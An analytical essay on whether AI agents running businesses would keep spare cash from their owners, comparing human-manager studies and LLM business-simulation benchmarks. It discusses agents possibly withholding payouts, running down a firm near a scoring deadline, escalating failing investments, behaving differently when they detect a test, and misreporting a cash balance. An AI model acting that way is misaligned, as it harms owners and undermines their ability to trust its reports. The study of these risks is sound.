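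Neither greed nor overconfidence explains the results of Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2003 study of American plants very well. During the 1980s, various states made hostile takeovers harder for companies incorporated there, wherever those companies had their plants. Two plants in the same town could therefore share a local economy while only one belonged to a protected company.

When state laws protected managers from takeovers, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. The firms closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Managers bent on expansion would have opened more plants, so Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that many managers prefer a quiet life. The laws may have changed other things too, and a firm's choice of state is not random. Still, some of the shareholders' loss in this study went to employees as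 higher pay, not to the managers or the firm's cash holdings.

### How much the managers took

Only the lawsuit study lets us compare what executives took with what the firm spent. Together, the eleven firms paid their top executives about $33 million extra out of about $2.5 billion in awards, a little over 1 per cent, or about 6 per cent without Pennzoil. The median share was higher, at 16 per cent, because several of the awards were small. The top executives' cash pay rose by a median of 84 per cent over the period.

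At Pennzoil, three executives retired soon after the award and collected over $20 million. Even on the lower estimate, the company's investments cost shareholders about a hundred times as much. Some of that loss was probably bad luck, but the gap is so large that poor investment still cost far more than pay.

The pay figures leave out perquisites such as company aircraft, which none of these studies measured. Some of the extra pay may have been a fair reward for pursuing the lawsuits, but Blanchard and colleagues find this implausible because lawyers, not managers, win lawsuits. If buying other companies helped managers keep their jobs, they also gained in a way that the pay figures do not show. In that case, their private benefit could have been a few more years' salary, while the shareholders paid for the whole acquisition.

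When a cash-rich company pays too much for another firm, its own shareholders lose, but the shareholders of the firm it buys receive the money. Jensen thought the oil companies' bad acquisitions did some good for this reason, since the companies might otherwise have spent the money drilling unprofitable wells.

These studies cannot show whether a manager made an acquisition because he wanted power, wanted his firm to survive, or sincerely thought the deal would be profitable. Blanchard and colleagues infer a wish for independence from how the acquisitions and buybacks fit together, but a manager who honestly believed his firm was worth saving could have done much the same. We also cannot tell from a discount of 12 to 58 cents on each dollar how much investors expected managers to consume, invest badly or hold for too long. The evidence on where the money went is stronger. Where researchers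 could trace it, most went into acquisitions and other spending that managers could present as business decisions, and relatively little went to the managers personally.

An owner whose AI manager draws no pay would save the extra pay, which came to a small part of the awards, but she could still bear the larger loss if the manager had some other reason to spend or keep the cash.

### How far the results apply to AI managers

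The simplest explanation of the lawsuit evidence is that managers wanted to keep their firms independent, and an AI agent could acquire the same aim from its instructions. If an owner told an agent to keep a listed company running as an independent business, the agent would have the same reason as the managers of the eleven firms to buy an unrelated business after a windfall, even if it did not fear dismissal. An agent told to maximise payouts would have no such reason, and a takeover bid might be the best outcome for its owner.

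The evidence on human managers also comes almost entirely from large public companies with many shareholders, few of whom could force a payout alone. The sole owner of a business run by an AI agent can withdraw the money herself if she knows it is spare. La Porta's results and the gains when oil companies faced takeovers both suggest that this sort of power makes a real difference.

AI managers could also be overconfident. Malmendier and Tate's measure would not detect this, because an AI agent has no options to hold, but an agent that overrates its projects would still spend more whenever it had cash. Human executives differ in how optimistic they are, which limits the damage across the economy. But if many firms used the same model, they would probably make the same mistake in the same year.

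Using the same model at many firms makes it easier to test. Blanchard and colleagues had to search seven years of newspapers to find eleven usable windfalls. An owner could give copies of one agent a simulated windfall thousands of times, keep the firm's prospects fixed, and count how often the agents returned the money to her. She could also change one sentence of the instructions and rerun the test, which would help to distinguish a badly chosen goal from bad judgement in a way that no study of human managers can. The results would be less useful if the agent could tell the money was not real and behaved differently as a result.

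## Monasteries, endowments and state firms whose managers could not own the profits

The executives in the corporate studies drew salaries and could own shares in their firms, but monks, university presidents and the directors of state factories could not own any part of what they managed. An AI manager is in the same position, so these institutions offer a partial test of what happens to spare money when its managers may not keep it.

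The comparison with AI managers is partial because monks and the other managers here still had a taste for perquisites, which an AI manager might lack. In the formula based on Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager with any such taste spends without limit on perquisites as his stake in the firm falls towards zero. A ban on owning the profits therefore removes a reason to be careful with them as well as a reason to steal them.

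### A rich abbey whose monks owned nothing

A Benedictine monk gave up all his personal property when he took his vows. He could not leave anything to a relative, so he lacked Robert Carter's reason for putting land in a small child's name. But his monastery could own as much land as people gave it. Donors gave land in return for prayers for their souls and expected the monks to hold daily services and help the poor.

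Westminster Abbey was one of the richest monasteries in England, and its records survive unusually well. The historian Barbara Harvey used them in *Living and dying in England, 1100-1540* to study the monks' charity, food, illnesses and servants. According to *Author dedicated to the life of Monks* (2025), a tribute to her work, she found that each monk had a right to 7,375 calories a day, nearly three times what an active man needs now.

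This figure is a monk's allowance, and he did not have to eat all of it. Monasteries gave leftover food to servants and the poor, so part of the allowance was wages or charity. The abbey also granted corrodies, promises of board and lodging for life, which supported people outside the community. Even so, the monks had first claim on the food, and their diet had moved far from their founder's rule. Saint Benedict allowed the meat of four-footed animals only to the sick. By the later Middle Ages, monks in many English houses regularly ate such meat in a second dining room, reasoning that the rule applied only in the main one.

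Boxley Abbey, a small Cistercian house in Kent, gives a better view of how extra income changed monks' lives. *Redressing the Balance*, a study of its accounts, follows John Herrietsham, who entered the abbey in 1345, was abbot by 1357 and held the post for at least fifty years. He tried to raise income from the estates and limit the household's spending, and in 1360 the abbey assessed all its revenues. Late in the century it also had income from its rood of grace, a crucifix that drew pilgrims. The kitchen and bursars' accounts show that spare income improved the monks' food and way of life. Few houses had a crucifix that earned money, so Boxley was probably not typical.

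Many religious houses stayed poor. The canonesses of White Ladies Priory, for example, had a total yearly income not much larger than the food allowance of one Westminster monk, according to God Gossip's *The medieval monks who 'delighted in fatness'*. Archaeologists have looked for traces of rich diets in monks' skeletons, but *Quality of Life in Medieval Monasteries and Nunneries* (2014) mentions an influential warning against drawing firm conclusions from such evidence.

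The evidence suggests that comfort rose where there was money to pay for it. Monks at Westminster could not turn the abbey's manors into family fortunes, but they decided together how to spend the rents, and the abbot of a great house lived much like a lord.

### Land that never came back

When a thirteenth-century landholder died, his lord usually profited. Under Magna Carta, the heir to a knight's fee (an estate that owed the service of one knight) paid the lord £5 to take it over. If the heir was a child, the lord could take the estate's income until the child came of age, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died or left an heir, so once it held a piece of land, the lord could no longer expect any of these gains.

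Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, which means "dead hand". According to the encyclopedia entry *Mortmain*, a 1217 revision of Magna Carta barred religious houses from taking land without permission from the Crown and the lord. *Mortmain, statute of* describes how some landholders gave their land to a religious house and received it back as its tenants, which freed them from the military service and other duties they owed their lords.

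In 1279 Edward I forbade these transfers, and anyone who broke the law forfeited the land. Fordham's online edition of the *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* describes the aim as keeping land from "immortal institutions", mainly the Church, because the state could neither control nor tax land they held.

A lord might worry about gifts of land to monasteries even if every gift was small. If landholders gave monasteries one acre in every 500 they still held each year, and the monasteries never sold any, the monasteries would hold about 10 per cent of the land after 50 years and 33 per cent after 200. They could build up this share of a country's land without any monk being greedy.

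Historians have questioned whether the Church was gaining land at a threatening rate by 1279. The Statute of Mortmain did not stop gifts of land to it. Within six months the Crown began to license exceptions, and it later used the licences to raise money. The accumulation ended only when Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land.

### Nonprofits with more money than they need

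In modern American charities, hospitals and private universities, a legal rule serves some of the same purpose as the monk's vow. A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to anyone who controls the organisation. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this the non-distribution constraint. It reassures donors, who can rarely check how their gifts were spent. It also leaves the organisation with no owner in the sense used here, because nobody is entitled to what is left over. Donors cannot ask for their money back, and the people the nonprofit serves cannot demand that it spend more on them.

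Many nonprofits build up an endowment, which is a fund of investments that helps to pay for their work. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, surveyed the possible reasons. A fund can act as a buffer that keeps services going in a bad year. It can also spread money fairly between generations of students, an idea that the economist James Tobin had developed, but Hansmann rejected this one. (If later students are richer than today's, as they usually have been, saving for them takes from the poorer group to give to the richer.)

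Hansmann's other explanations concern the managers, whose jobs are safer and work lighter when the fund is large. He also thought that many universities treat keeping up an endowment as "an objective in its own right". This explanation carries over most easily to an AI manager because it does not require personal gain.

Rankings and reputation also push universities to preserve and grow their endowments. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) points out that a president who spent the fund down would lose prestige and struggle to attract donors, since few alumni want to pay for twenty good years followed by obscurity. *Scarcity Amidst University Endowments* describes the fund as a signal of excellence that gets stronger with size, even after the fund is big enough for the university's needs. If so, a university has a reason to keep growing its fund however large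 it gets.

Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, tested whether large funds harm the people nonprofits serve. According to Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, a large fund can be sensible because it protects an organisation against bad years, but it also gives managers more discretion. Core and colleagues used a model by Fisman and Hubbard to predict the size of fund each nonprofit should have, based on factors such as how uncertain its income was. They counted anything above the prediction as excess, and examined a broad sample of organisations from 1992 to 2001.

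They considered three explanations for the excess. The organisation might be saving for growth, such as a new building. Its donors might watch the managers closely enough to safely trust them with more money. Or the managers might be keeping money they should have spent.

Most excess funds lasted for years, and the organisations with them did not expand their services or investments faster than others, so growth probably does not explain the funds. These organisations also spent a smaller share of their budgets on charitable work and more on administration and fundraising, and paid their chief executives, officers and directors more. If donors had monitored them closely, the reverse should have been true.

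These results fit the idea that managers benefit from money they cannot own, but they do not show that the fund caused the higher pay. An organisation with a skilled chief executive might pay more and save more for that reason alone, and a model that predicts the "right" fund size will always class some organisations as having too much. Fund size does seem to affect the pay of the people who invest the money, though. *Paying Managers of Complex Portfolios* reports that the chief investment officers of larger endowments earn significantly more, and that the effect is strongest for their bonuses.

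Core and colleagues also found no sign that the managers used the excess to increase investment, whereas most of the companies that won lawsuits spent the money on acquisitions. One likely reason is that nobody can take over a charity by buying its shares, so its managers can safely leave the money in the fund. The sole owner of a private business run by an AI agent would not face takeover bids either. If her agent had a reason to keep money, it would probably build up a large balance more often than make acquisitions.

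### Universities that paid out less when they needed it more

Most American universities have a written rule for how much of the endowment to spend each year. A typical rule is 5 per cent of the fund's average value over three years. Using an average smooths the payments. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a fund that grows from $70 million and then loses $20 million in Year 4.

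| | Fund at start of year | Payout under the rule | Payout as a share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | $90 million | $4.0 million | 4.4 per cent |
| Year 4 | $100 million | $4.5 million | 4.5 per cent |
| Year 5 | $80 million | $4.5 million | 5.6 per cent |
| Year 6 | $80 million | $4.3 million | 5.4 per cent |

The payout hardly changes when the fund loses a fifth of its value, so the fund acts as a buffer. Brown and colleagues checked whether universities followed their payout rules in practice. They used data on universities that award doctorates from 1987 to 2009, which included the fall in technology shares in 2001–2002 and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Just over 200 of these universities reported their endowments in 2008. The researchers compared universities of the same type, in the same state and year, whose endowments had performed differently.

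The universities followed their payout rules after gains, but many paid out less than the rules prescribed after losses. The cuts came entirely from universities whose funds were within 10 per cent of their value when the current president took office. The president in the example might have arrived when the fund stood at $80 million. If she followed the rule in Year 5 and investments earned nothing, the fund would drop to $75.5 million, leaving a loss on her record. By paying out less, she could keep the fund closer to $80 million. Presidents usually have the influence to do this, since they sit on the investment committee at more than two-thirds of endowments.

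Universities cut teaching and support staff after endowment losses, but not administrators. When an endowment lost an amount equal to 10 per cent of its university's yearly budget, the university cut its tenured and tenure-track faculty by 2.9 per cent that year and by a further 6.1 per cent the next, compared with universities that had smaller losses. At a university with 1,000 such faculty, this would mean about 90 fewer over two years. The cuts to secretaries and maintenance workers were similar.

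*The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (2019) later disputed this pattern. It covered more than 700 universities over the same years, found that payouts responded equally to gains and losses, and concluded that fears of hoarding "may be misplaced". Both results could be right if hoarding happens mainly at research universities whose endowments are near their value when the president took office, because a larger and more varied sample would dilute the effect. But the earlier result would then depend on a narrow group, which is a reason for some caution.

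The president's benchmark is the most useful part of this study for an owner, because an AI manager could acquire a similar benchmark without any pride. If an owner judged an agent by whether the bank balance had grown since its appointment, the agent would face the same problem as the president, and it might cut her payouts after a bad quarter, just when she needed the money.

Legislators have tried to limit hoarding, for example by requiring private foundations, but not universities, to pay out a minimum each year. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes proposals in 2025 to raise the tax on some universities' endowments from 1.4 to 21 per cent.

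### Firms that could not fail

Factories in the socialist economies of Eastern Europe belonged to the state, and their directors could not own shares or keep the profits. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described how they behaved in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). His central idea was the soft budget constraint. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) explains that a state firm that made losses would never shut down, because the state always covered them.

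Suppose a project costs £100 and is equally likely to return £160 or nothing. Its average return is £80, so an owner would turn it down. A firm with a soft budget gains £60 if the project succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, because the state makes up the loss. The firm's director therefore sees an average gain of £30 and will ask for the money. The same applies to almost any project with some chance of success.

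Kornai used the term "investment hunger" for socialist firms' constant demand for more machines and buildings. He thought managers in every system want their organisations to grow, partly for standing and partly because they believe in the work. Under capitalism, the fear of bankruptcy restrains them. Directors of socialist firms did not face that threat, and they asked for almost as much steel when its price rose. Planners had to ration supplies, and the shortages affected managers, planners and consumers. Although the public owned the firms, their expansion mostly brought it queues.

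*János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* argues that socialist economies failed mainly because of a lack of knowledge rather than poor incentives. Without real markets, people could not work out which firms and projects were worth funding, and this led to soft budgets. If this is right, completely selfless directors would have had much the same trouble.

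Either reading implies the same risk for a business run by an AI agent. An owner who refills the account whenever the agent runs short has given it a soft budget. If she has told it to grow the business, and her top-ups keep failed projects from limiting later ones, the agent has no reason to turn down a poor project. She also loses the information that running out of money would have given her.

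### Chinese state firms that paid no dividends

Until the reforms of the 1980s, Chinese state firms handed all their profits to the government, which paid for their investments and covered their losses. In 1978 these payments made up more than half of government revenue. The system gave managers little reason to make a profit, so the government began to let firms keep some of their profits and spend part of what they kept on bonuses and staff welfare. Each firm negotiated its own share, and the government's revenue from firms fell sharply.

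In 1994 the government replaced the negotiations with a uniform tax. As sole owner, the state was still entitled to all the after-tax profit, but it decided to let firms keep it for an unspecified period. The precise reasons are unclear, according to the World Bank's *SOE Dividends* (2005), a policy note by three of the bank's Beijing staff. Reformers wanted managers to be more independent of officials. There was also little to collect, because the profits of industrial state firms came to only 1.8 per cent of national output that year.

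The profits then recovered, but the arrangement stayed. In 2003 state firms outside finance earned 759 billion yuan, or about $92 billion according to Caixin Global's *The World Bank's Role in the Transformation of China's State Sector* (2019). That equalled 6.5 per cent of national output and 35 per cent of government revenue. The large firms under the central government made 400 billion yuan in 2004 and 299 billion in the first half of 2005. None paid a dividend to any government body.

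Their accounts could easily have misled an outsider about how much profit reached the state. Many groups had listed part of their business on a stock exchange, and some large listed firms paid out 20 to 60 per cent of their earnings, including the oil company PetroChina, which paid 31 per cent. But the state's share of those dividends went to a state-owned parent company, which kept the money. According to the World Bank note, parents spent such money on restructuring their groups and sometimes on poor investments, including property speculation. An owner whose AI agent sets up subsidiaries should therefore count only the payouts that reach the owner.

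The retained money helped pay for an investment boom. The retained earnings of all Chinese enterprises, including private ones, were about 20 per cent of national output, twice the share in the United States or France, and financed more than half of enterprise investment. Total investment was about 45 per cent of national output in 2005, and Stephen Roach, then chief economist at Morgan Stanley, warned that it might pass 50 per cent (China Daily, 2006). In Japan and South Korea, investment had never gone much above the low 40s during their fastest growth.

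It is harder to say how much of this investment was wasteful. The World Bank note predicted poor results because nobody outside the firms examined their plans. For example, steel companies might spend their high profits on more steelworks in an industry heading for oversupply. But the note did not measure the returns on the retained profits. China was growing quickly and had many good projects, and private firms retained their earnings too, so missing dividends cannot explain the whole investment boom. The Australian Treasury's *China's unfinished state-owned enterprise reforms* also lists costly social duties and weak competition among the reasons state firms tend to be less efficient than private ones.

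The profits that state firms kept could have paid for public services. In 2002 the firms made 558.9 billion yuan in profit, and a dividend of 4.8 per cent of that would have covered all 27 billion yuan in fees that families paid to primary and junior secondary schools. Profits had risen in large part because the state had taken over many of the firms' old costs, such as schools, hospitals and support for laid-off workers.

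In a note, World Bank staff quoted a Scandinavian official's rule that a wholly state-owned company should pay out all its profit unless it can show investments that promise a reasonable return for the risk. Under the 1994 arrangement, by contrast, the firm kept everything unless the owner made a case for taking it. The staff also worried that the agency representing the state as shareholder might keep the dividends for its own purposes. If a subsidiary, its parent and the agency each passed on half, the treasury would get an eighth of the subsidiary's profit.

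In 2007 the Chinese government began to collect part of the profits of central state firms, at first no more than 10 per cent. Lin, Liu and colleagues found in *State Controlling Shareholders and Payout Policy* that as the share parent companies had to hand over rose, their listed subsidiaries cut their own dividends significantly. The cuts may have been meant to keep cash in the group. If a parent owns 60 per cent of a subsidiary, a dividend of 100 million yuan sends 40 million to outside shareholders, and cancelling it keeps that money in the group. If that was the motive, outside investors bore part of the cost of the state's dividend.

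The managers of these firms did not own the profits, but they gained from keeping them in the firm. Retained profits had paid for bonuses and staff welfare since the 1980s. The Communist Party appointed the heads of the largest firms and could promote them to government posts.

### Ownership forbidden, comfort and rank allowed

All these institutions built up money or land that nobody in charge could legally take for themselves, so managers can withhold profits without owning them. But each institution still gave its managers some personal benefit, and in most cases we cannot tell how much that mattered. The table therefore also gives an instruction that might lead an AI manager with none of those benefits to behave similarly.

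| Institution | Who could demand the money | What managers still gained | An instruction that might have a similar effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monasteries | Nobody except the king | Food, comfort and an abbot's rank | Preserve the property for ever |
| University endowments | Nobody, since donors cannot reclaim gifts | Pay, prestige and a safer job | Do not let the fund fall below its starting value |
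| Socialist factories | The state, which also covered their losses | Standing and a larger organisation | Expand, and ask for more when the money runs out |
| Chinese state firms | The state, which chose not to | Bonuses, staff welfare and promotion | Keep what is left after tax until told otherwise |

The endowment study comes closest to isolating a motive, because it links the cuts to a president's own record. Even there, concern for reputation and a sincere wish to protect the university would lead to the same decision. The monastic evidence is the weakest on motive, because monks who cared nothing for food would still have kept land that donors had given for prayers meant to continue forever.

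Weak or absent owners may explain why these institutions kept their returns as much as the managers' tastes do. The monasteries' medieval donors were dead and donors to modern endowments have no claim on the money, so neither could ask for a payout. An AI agent's owner can, which makes the Chinese state firms the nearest comparison. The state had a clear legal right to their profits and could have claimed them in any year, but it left them with the firms for thirteen years, and the managers did not have to refuse it a payout in that time.

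## Simulated firms run by AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have had language models run simulated companies for months or years of simulated time. The results show in some detail what the models do with a firm's money, but at least three of the four main tests give the agent no way to pay the firm's owner. Those tests therefore can't show whether the agent would withhold returns. The evidence from Chinese state firms has a similar gap, because the state went so long without collecting their profits that nobody learned whether the managers would have paid.

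### Five hundred days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. If its cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days.

The agent has 34 tools. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for product development and customer support, rent computing capacity, negotiate with business customers and research the market. It also has a database of 19 tables, which it searches by writing its own programs. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

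Each day the simulator adds subscription and advertising revenue to the company's cash and subtracts its costs. The agent has no tool for paying an owner, and the daily calculation includes no such payment. The balance earns no interest. Any money the agent doesn't spend on the business stays in the account until the simulation ends.

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested 16 models, running each three times. The figures below come from the version of the paper current in July 2026. Results in earlier versions and press reports differ.

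| Manager | Bankrupt runs out of three | Final cash in best run | How it ran the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million | Kept a fairly small customer base into the last week and went on changing its plans |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million | Grew fastest, then ran down to no customers by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million | Grew early, built a cash cushion, became passive and had no customers by mid-run |
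| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 | Cut spending early, waited and protected its cash |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 | Reached $6.58 million partway through a run, then lost it |
| Rule-based program | n/a | $15.8 million | Fixed prices and a fixed budget for one customer group |

Only the first three of the 16 models finished any run above $1 million. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and four models went bankrupt every time. An owner who had put up the money would have lost some of it with the other 13 models because of poor management, with no sign that any agent was working against her.

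None of the models beat the rule-based program, which uses no language model. The comparison favors the program, though, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it under the same simulated conditions and reported the best. They also let it use a table of which advertising channels work for which customers, which the agents had to work out themselves. The program's result shows that profitable investments were available, and Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a nearly perfect manager could have finished with $2.2 billion.

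### The cash cushion

Claude Opus 4.8 explored many strategies at first and became more passive once it had money in the bank. A human manager who did this might be enjoying the quiet life that Hicks described. But an agent scored on final cash should hold its money if it can't find a project that will pay for itself by day 500, so Claude may have been passive because it was pursuing the goal it was given. It may also have been making a mistake, since the rule-based program made over six times as much by continuing to spend. We can't tell from the cash balance alone whether a manager likes holding spare cash or has run out of ideas.

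The score leaves out what a real owner could have earned by investing the cash elsewhere. If $2.4 million sat idle for the last 250 days, an owner who could earn 8 per cent a year on it would lose about $130,000.

The score also leaves out everything the company owns apart from cash. A firm with $2 million and no customers would score higher than a firm with $1.9 million and thousands of subscribers, although almost any buyer would pay more for the second. This gives an agent a reason to let the business decline as the deadline approaches. Near the end of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $14,000 over four weeks. That made sense in a simulation that was about to stop, but it could have hurt an owner who meant to keep the company.

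GPT-5.5's results give the best argument for payouts. All three of its runs ended with $33,000 or less, so nearly all of the $6.58 million was gone. An owner who had withdrawn half at the peak would have had $3.29 million, whatever the agent did next. In the calculation of unpaid profits, a yearly risk of 2 per cent was enough to make waiting expensive, and these agents went bankrupt in more than half their runs.

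Chen and colleagues also had each agent forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the early weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. An agent that had to pay out the firm's spare cash would need this skill, because it must predict what the firm will need to know how much is spare.

The results also depended on the software around the model. Most runs used a simple setup that cleared the agent's working memory every simulated week, except for its instructions and a file of its own notes. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in popular coding tools instead, both took fewer actions per day and did worse.

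### Eleven years as a lender's finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer test called EnterpriseArena. The agent acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lending company that starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. The simulation covers 132 months, with economic conditions taken from real data for 2015 to 2025.

Each month, the agent can consult its staff up to 20 times and then take one of three actions. It can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money by borrowing or selling shares, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so the agent has to seek it before the company urgently needs it. None of these actions lets the agent return money to shareholders or even decide how much the company lends.

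If cash ever falls below zero, the agent scores nothing. If the company survives, the score is

5 × revenue in the last 12 months + final cash − $5,000 × number of staff consultations

Han and colleagues tested 11 models and two experienced finance professionals. These are some of the averages, which include the runs that failed:

| Manager | Runs that survived | Score | Final cash | Outside money raised |
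|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100 per cent | $152.2 million | $136.7 million | $207.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 per cent | $78.8 million | $65.3 million | $92.4 million |
| GLM-5 | 20 per cent | $29.2 million | $23.9 million | $73.0 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 per cent | $26.1 million | $16.7 million | $61.9 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 per cent | $20.0 million | $16.5 million | $31.3 million |
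| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | −$2.6 million | $1.7 million |

Han and colleagues report that 16 per cent of the models' runs survived, although the survival rates they list for the 11 models average about 19 per cent. Five models did not survive any of their runs. Size didn't help much, as the small Qwen model scored nearly five times as high as a version with over 40 times as many parameters.

Most of the failures came around months 40 to 60, when the economy turned down. The professionals had prepared by building up more than $150 million in the first 20 months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 per cent of months, and its average peak balance of about $39 million didn't last. So firms in this test had a good reason to retain cash, and an owner who insisted on emptying the account every quarter would probably have lost the company.

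The amount is harder to justify. The professionals' average score and final cash imply that the company's revenue was only about $3 million a year, so they finished with more than 40 times that in the bank. Their balance had peaked at $181 million on average. The results don't show how much of that an owner could safely have taken, because the agent had no way to pay any of it out.

The score also counts borrowed cash. If an agent borrows $10 million and leaves it in the bank, its final cash rises by $10 million less interest, and the score deducts nothing for the debt. If the agent sells new shares, the score rises too, although the existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. In effect, the agent's target is what Donaldson called corporate wealth, the purchasing power that management controls. Han and colleagues instructed each agent to treat a positive cash balance as its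 main objective, and their instructions don't include the owners' return.

Neither CEO-Bench nor EnterpriseArena can show whether an agent would pay money out to its owner, since both score it on the balance it keeps. An agent told to finish with as much cash as possible would have reason to refuse a payout, as the £40,000 dividend example showed. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at running a firm, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent is loyal to the firm's owner.

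### A vending machine and a firm with too many divisions

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. In the second version of the test, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over five 365-day runs, according to Chen and colleagues, who compare that version with their own test. After an unsettled start, the balance rose steadily as the agent restocked the machine and sold the goods.

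This may be the clearest case of free cash flow in any of the simulations. If $500 was enough to start the business, it is hard to see why the agent needed 11 times as much to keep the machine full. Chen and colleagues compared only how the balance grew, not whether the agent could have sent the surplus to an owner. They also criticise the original design because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

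The fourth test is also called CEO-Bench, but different researchers made it. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent heads a company with several business units and decides how much capital to move between them. Its finance, technology, operations and marketing executives give it conflicting advice. Dai and colleagues ran five models, most of them small, once on each of 13 scenarios. They used fixed rules to score each plan on how well it balanced the advice and on whether it moved capital boldly enough, fitted earlier decisions and obeyed the constraints.

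The models usually produced valid plans. Their most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. In one scenario, the market for a fast-growing unit had shrunk by 35 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3 per cent of the company's capital, on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential, and scored 35 out of 100. Qwen-Plus moved 22 per cent and scored 88.

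In this test, a manager can take money out of a failing unit but can't return it to the owners, because the instructions require the total removed from some units to equal the total added to others. Suppose a company has three units that earn 3, 4 and 5 per cent on new money, and its owners could earn 8 per cent elsewhere. The best allowed plan puts the money into the third unit, where each pound is worth 62½p to the owners. Each pound paid out would be worth a full pound to them, but the rules would class that plan as invalid.

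Chandler's general office poses the same problem. A model could get full marks on the test while over-investing in every scenario. The preference for small shifts could also carry over to payouts, which are large and hard to reverse, but nobody has tested this.

### Money for failing projects

Managers often over-invest by continuing to fund a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, people were most likely to do it when they had chosen the project themselves.

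Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted that experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini model and ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first, the model played a financial executive who put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two.

The model gave the chosen division $14.4 million on average if it had done well and $4.7 million if it had done badly. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the failing division got slightly more, $5.2 million. So the model was a little harsher on its own failed choices than on a predecessor's, the opposite of the human pattern.

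A second study, in which the model advised a human executive, is hard to interpret. The model never backed a plan to put more money into a failing division, which fits the first study. But it backed 86 per cent of plans to move money out of a division that had recovered, and only 13 per cent of plans to move it out of one that was still declining.

The other two studies found much more escalation. In the third, two copies of the model exchanged messages before deciding. They escalated in 46 per cent of trials when one was in charge and the other advised, and in 99 per cent when they were equals. These rates deserve some caution because Barkett and colleagues also report that the average share of money that went to one of the divisions was 46 per cent in one group, 99 per cent in the other and 49 per cent overall, which is impossible with two groups of almost equal size.

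In the fourth study, Barkett and colleagues had the model play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years and held stock options tied to it. The executive was also getting divorced, feared losing his job and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60 per cent in 97 per cent of trials.

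Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving an AI manager a household. The model had no children, but it acted much as a man in that position might. The prompt gave it a life story and also told it to think about its legacy. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the money, not with the same decision made by an executive without the life story, so they can't tell which part of the prompt mattered.

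The first study is mildly reassuring for owners about one cause of over-investment, because a single agent with a plain instruction didn't protect its earlier choices. But an owner could bring the problem back by giving the agent a character with a career to defend, or by putting two agents jointly in charge of the budget. And when the model cut a failing division's share to $4.7 million, the other $15.3 million went to the second division, because the task was to divide the whole $20 million, with no option to give any back.

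The results may not hold for other models. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that tested several families of models on experiments designed for people, found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. On questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often answered rationally. Escalation probably involves both, since a manager may dislike admitting a loss and may also overrate the chance of recovery. So a newer model might be more prone to escalation than o4-mini.

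### Honest accounts

A manager who wanted to keep money from an owner might also try to hide it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, studied a related temptation by asking people and language models to act as chief financial officer of a company that has long published biased figures. Investors know about the bias and correct for it, so switching to accurate figures might mislead them for a while.

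For example, suppose a company always overstates its profit by 10 per cent. When it earns £100 million, it reports £110 million, and investors work back to the right number. If one year it honestly reports £100 million without warning, the figure will mislead investors who make the usual correction. They will conclude that it earned only about £91 million, at least until they learn about the change.

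Bertomeu and colleagues found that the models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than the people did, and gave less weight to competing ethical considerations. The models responded more consistently to ethical guidance from an institution, while the people became more indecisive under pressure from management. The models' moral judgments also agreed more closely with the policies they recommended than the people's did.

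If these answers carry over to real conduct, an owner has less reason to fear false accounts from an AI manager than from a human one. That would help more against skimming, which depends on false records, than against poor reinvestment. An agent could reinvest poorly for years while answering every question truthfully, if the owner never asked what the retained money was earning.

An honest agent can also report a wrong figure because it hasn't checked. In one EnterpriseArena run, GPT-5.4 justified doing nothing by citing the previous month's balance of $37.4 million. The company had $34.4 million by then, and its cash was falling. An owner who relied on the agent's account would have missed the decline, even though the agent wasn't hiding anything.

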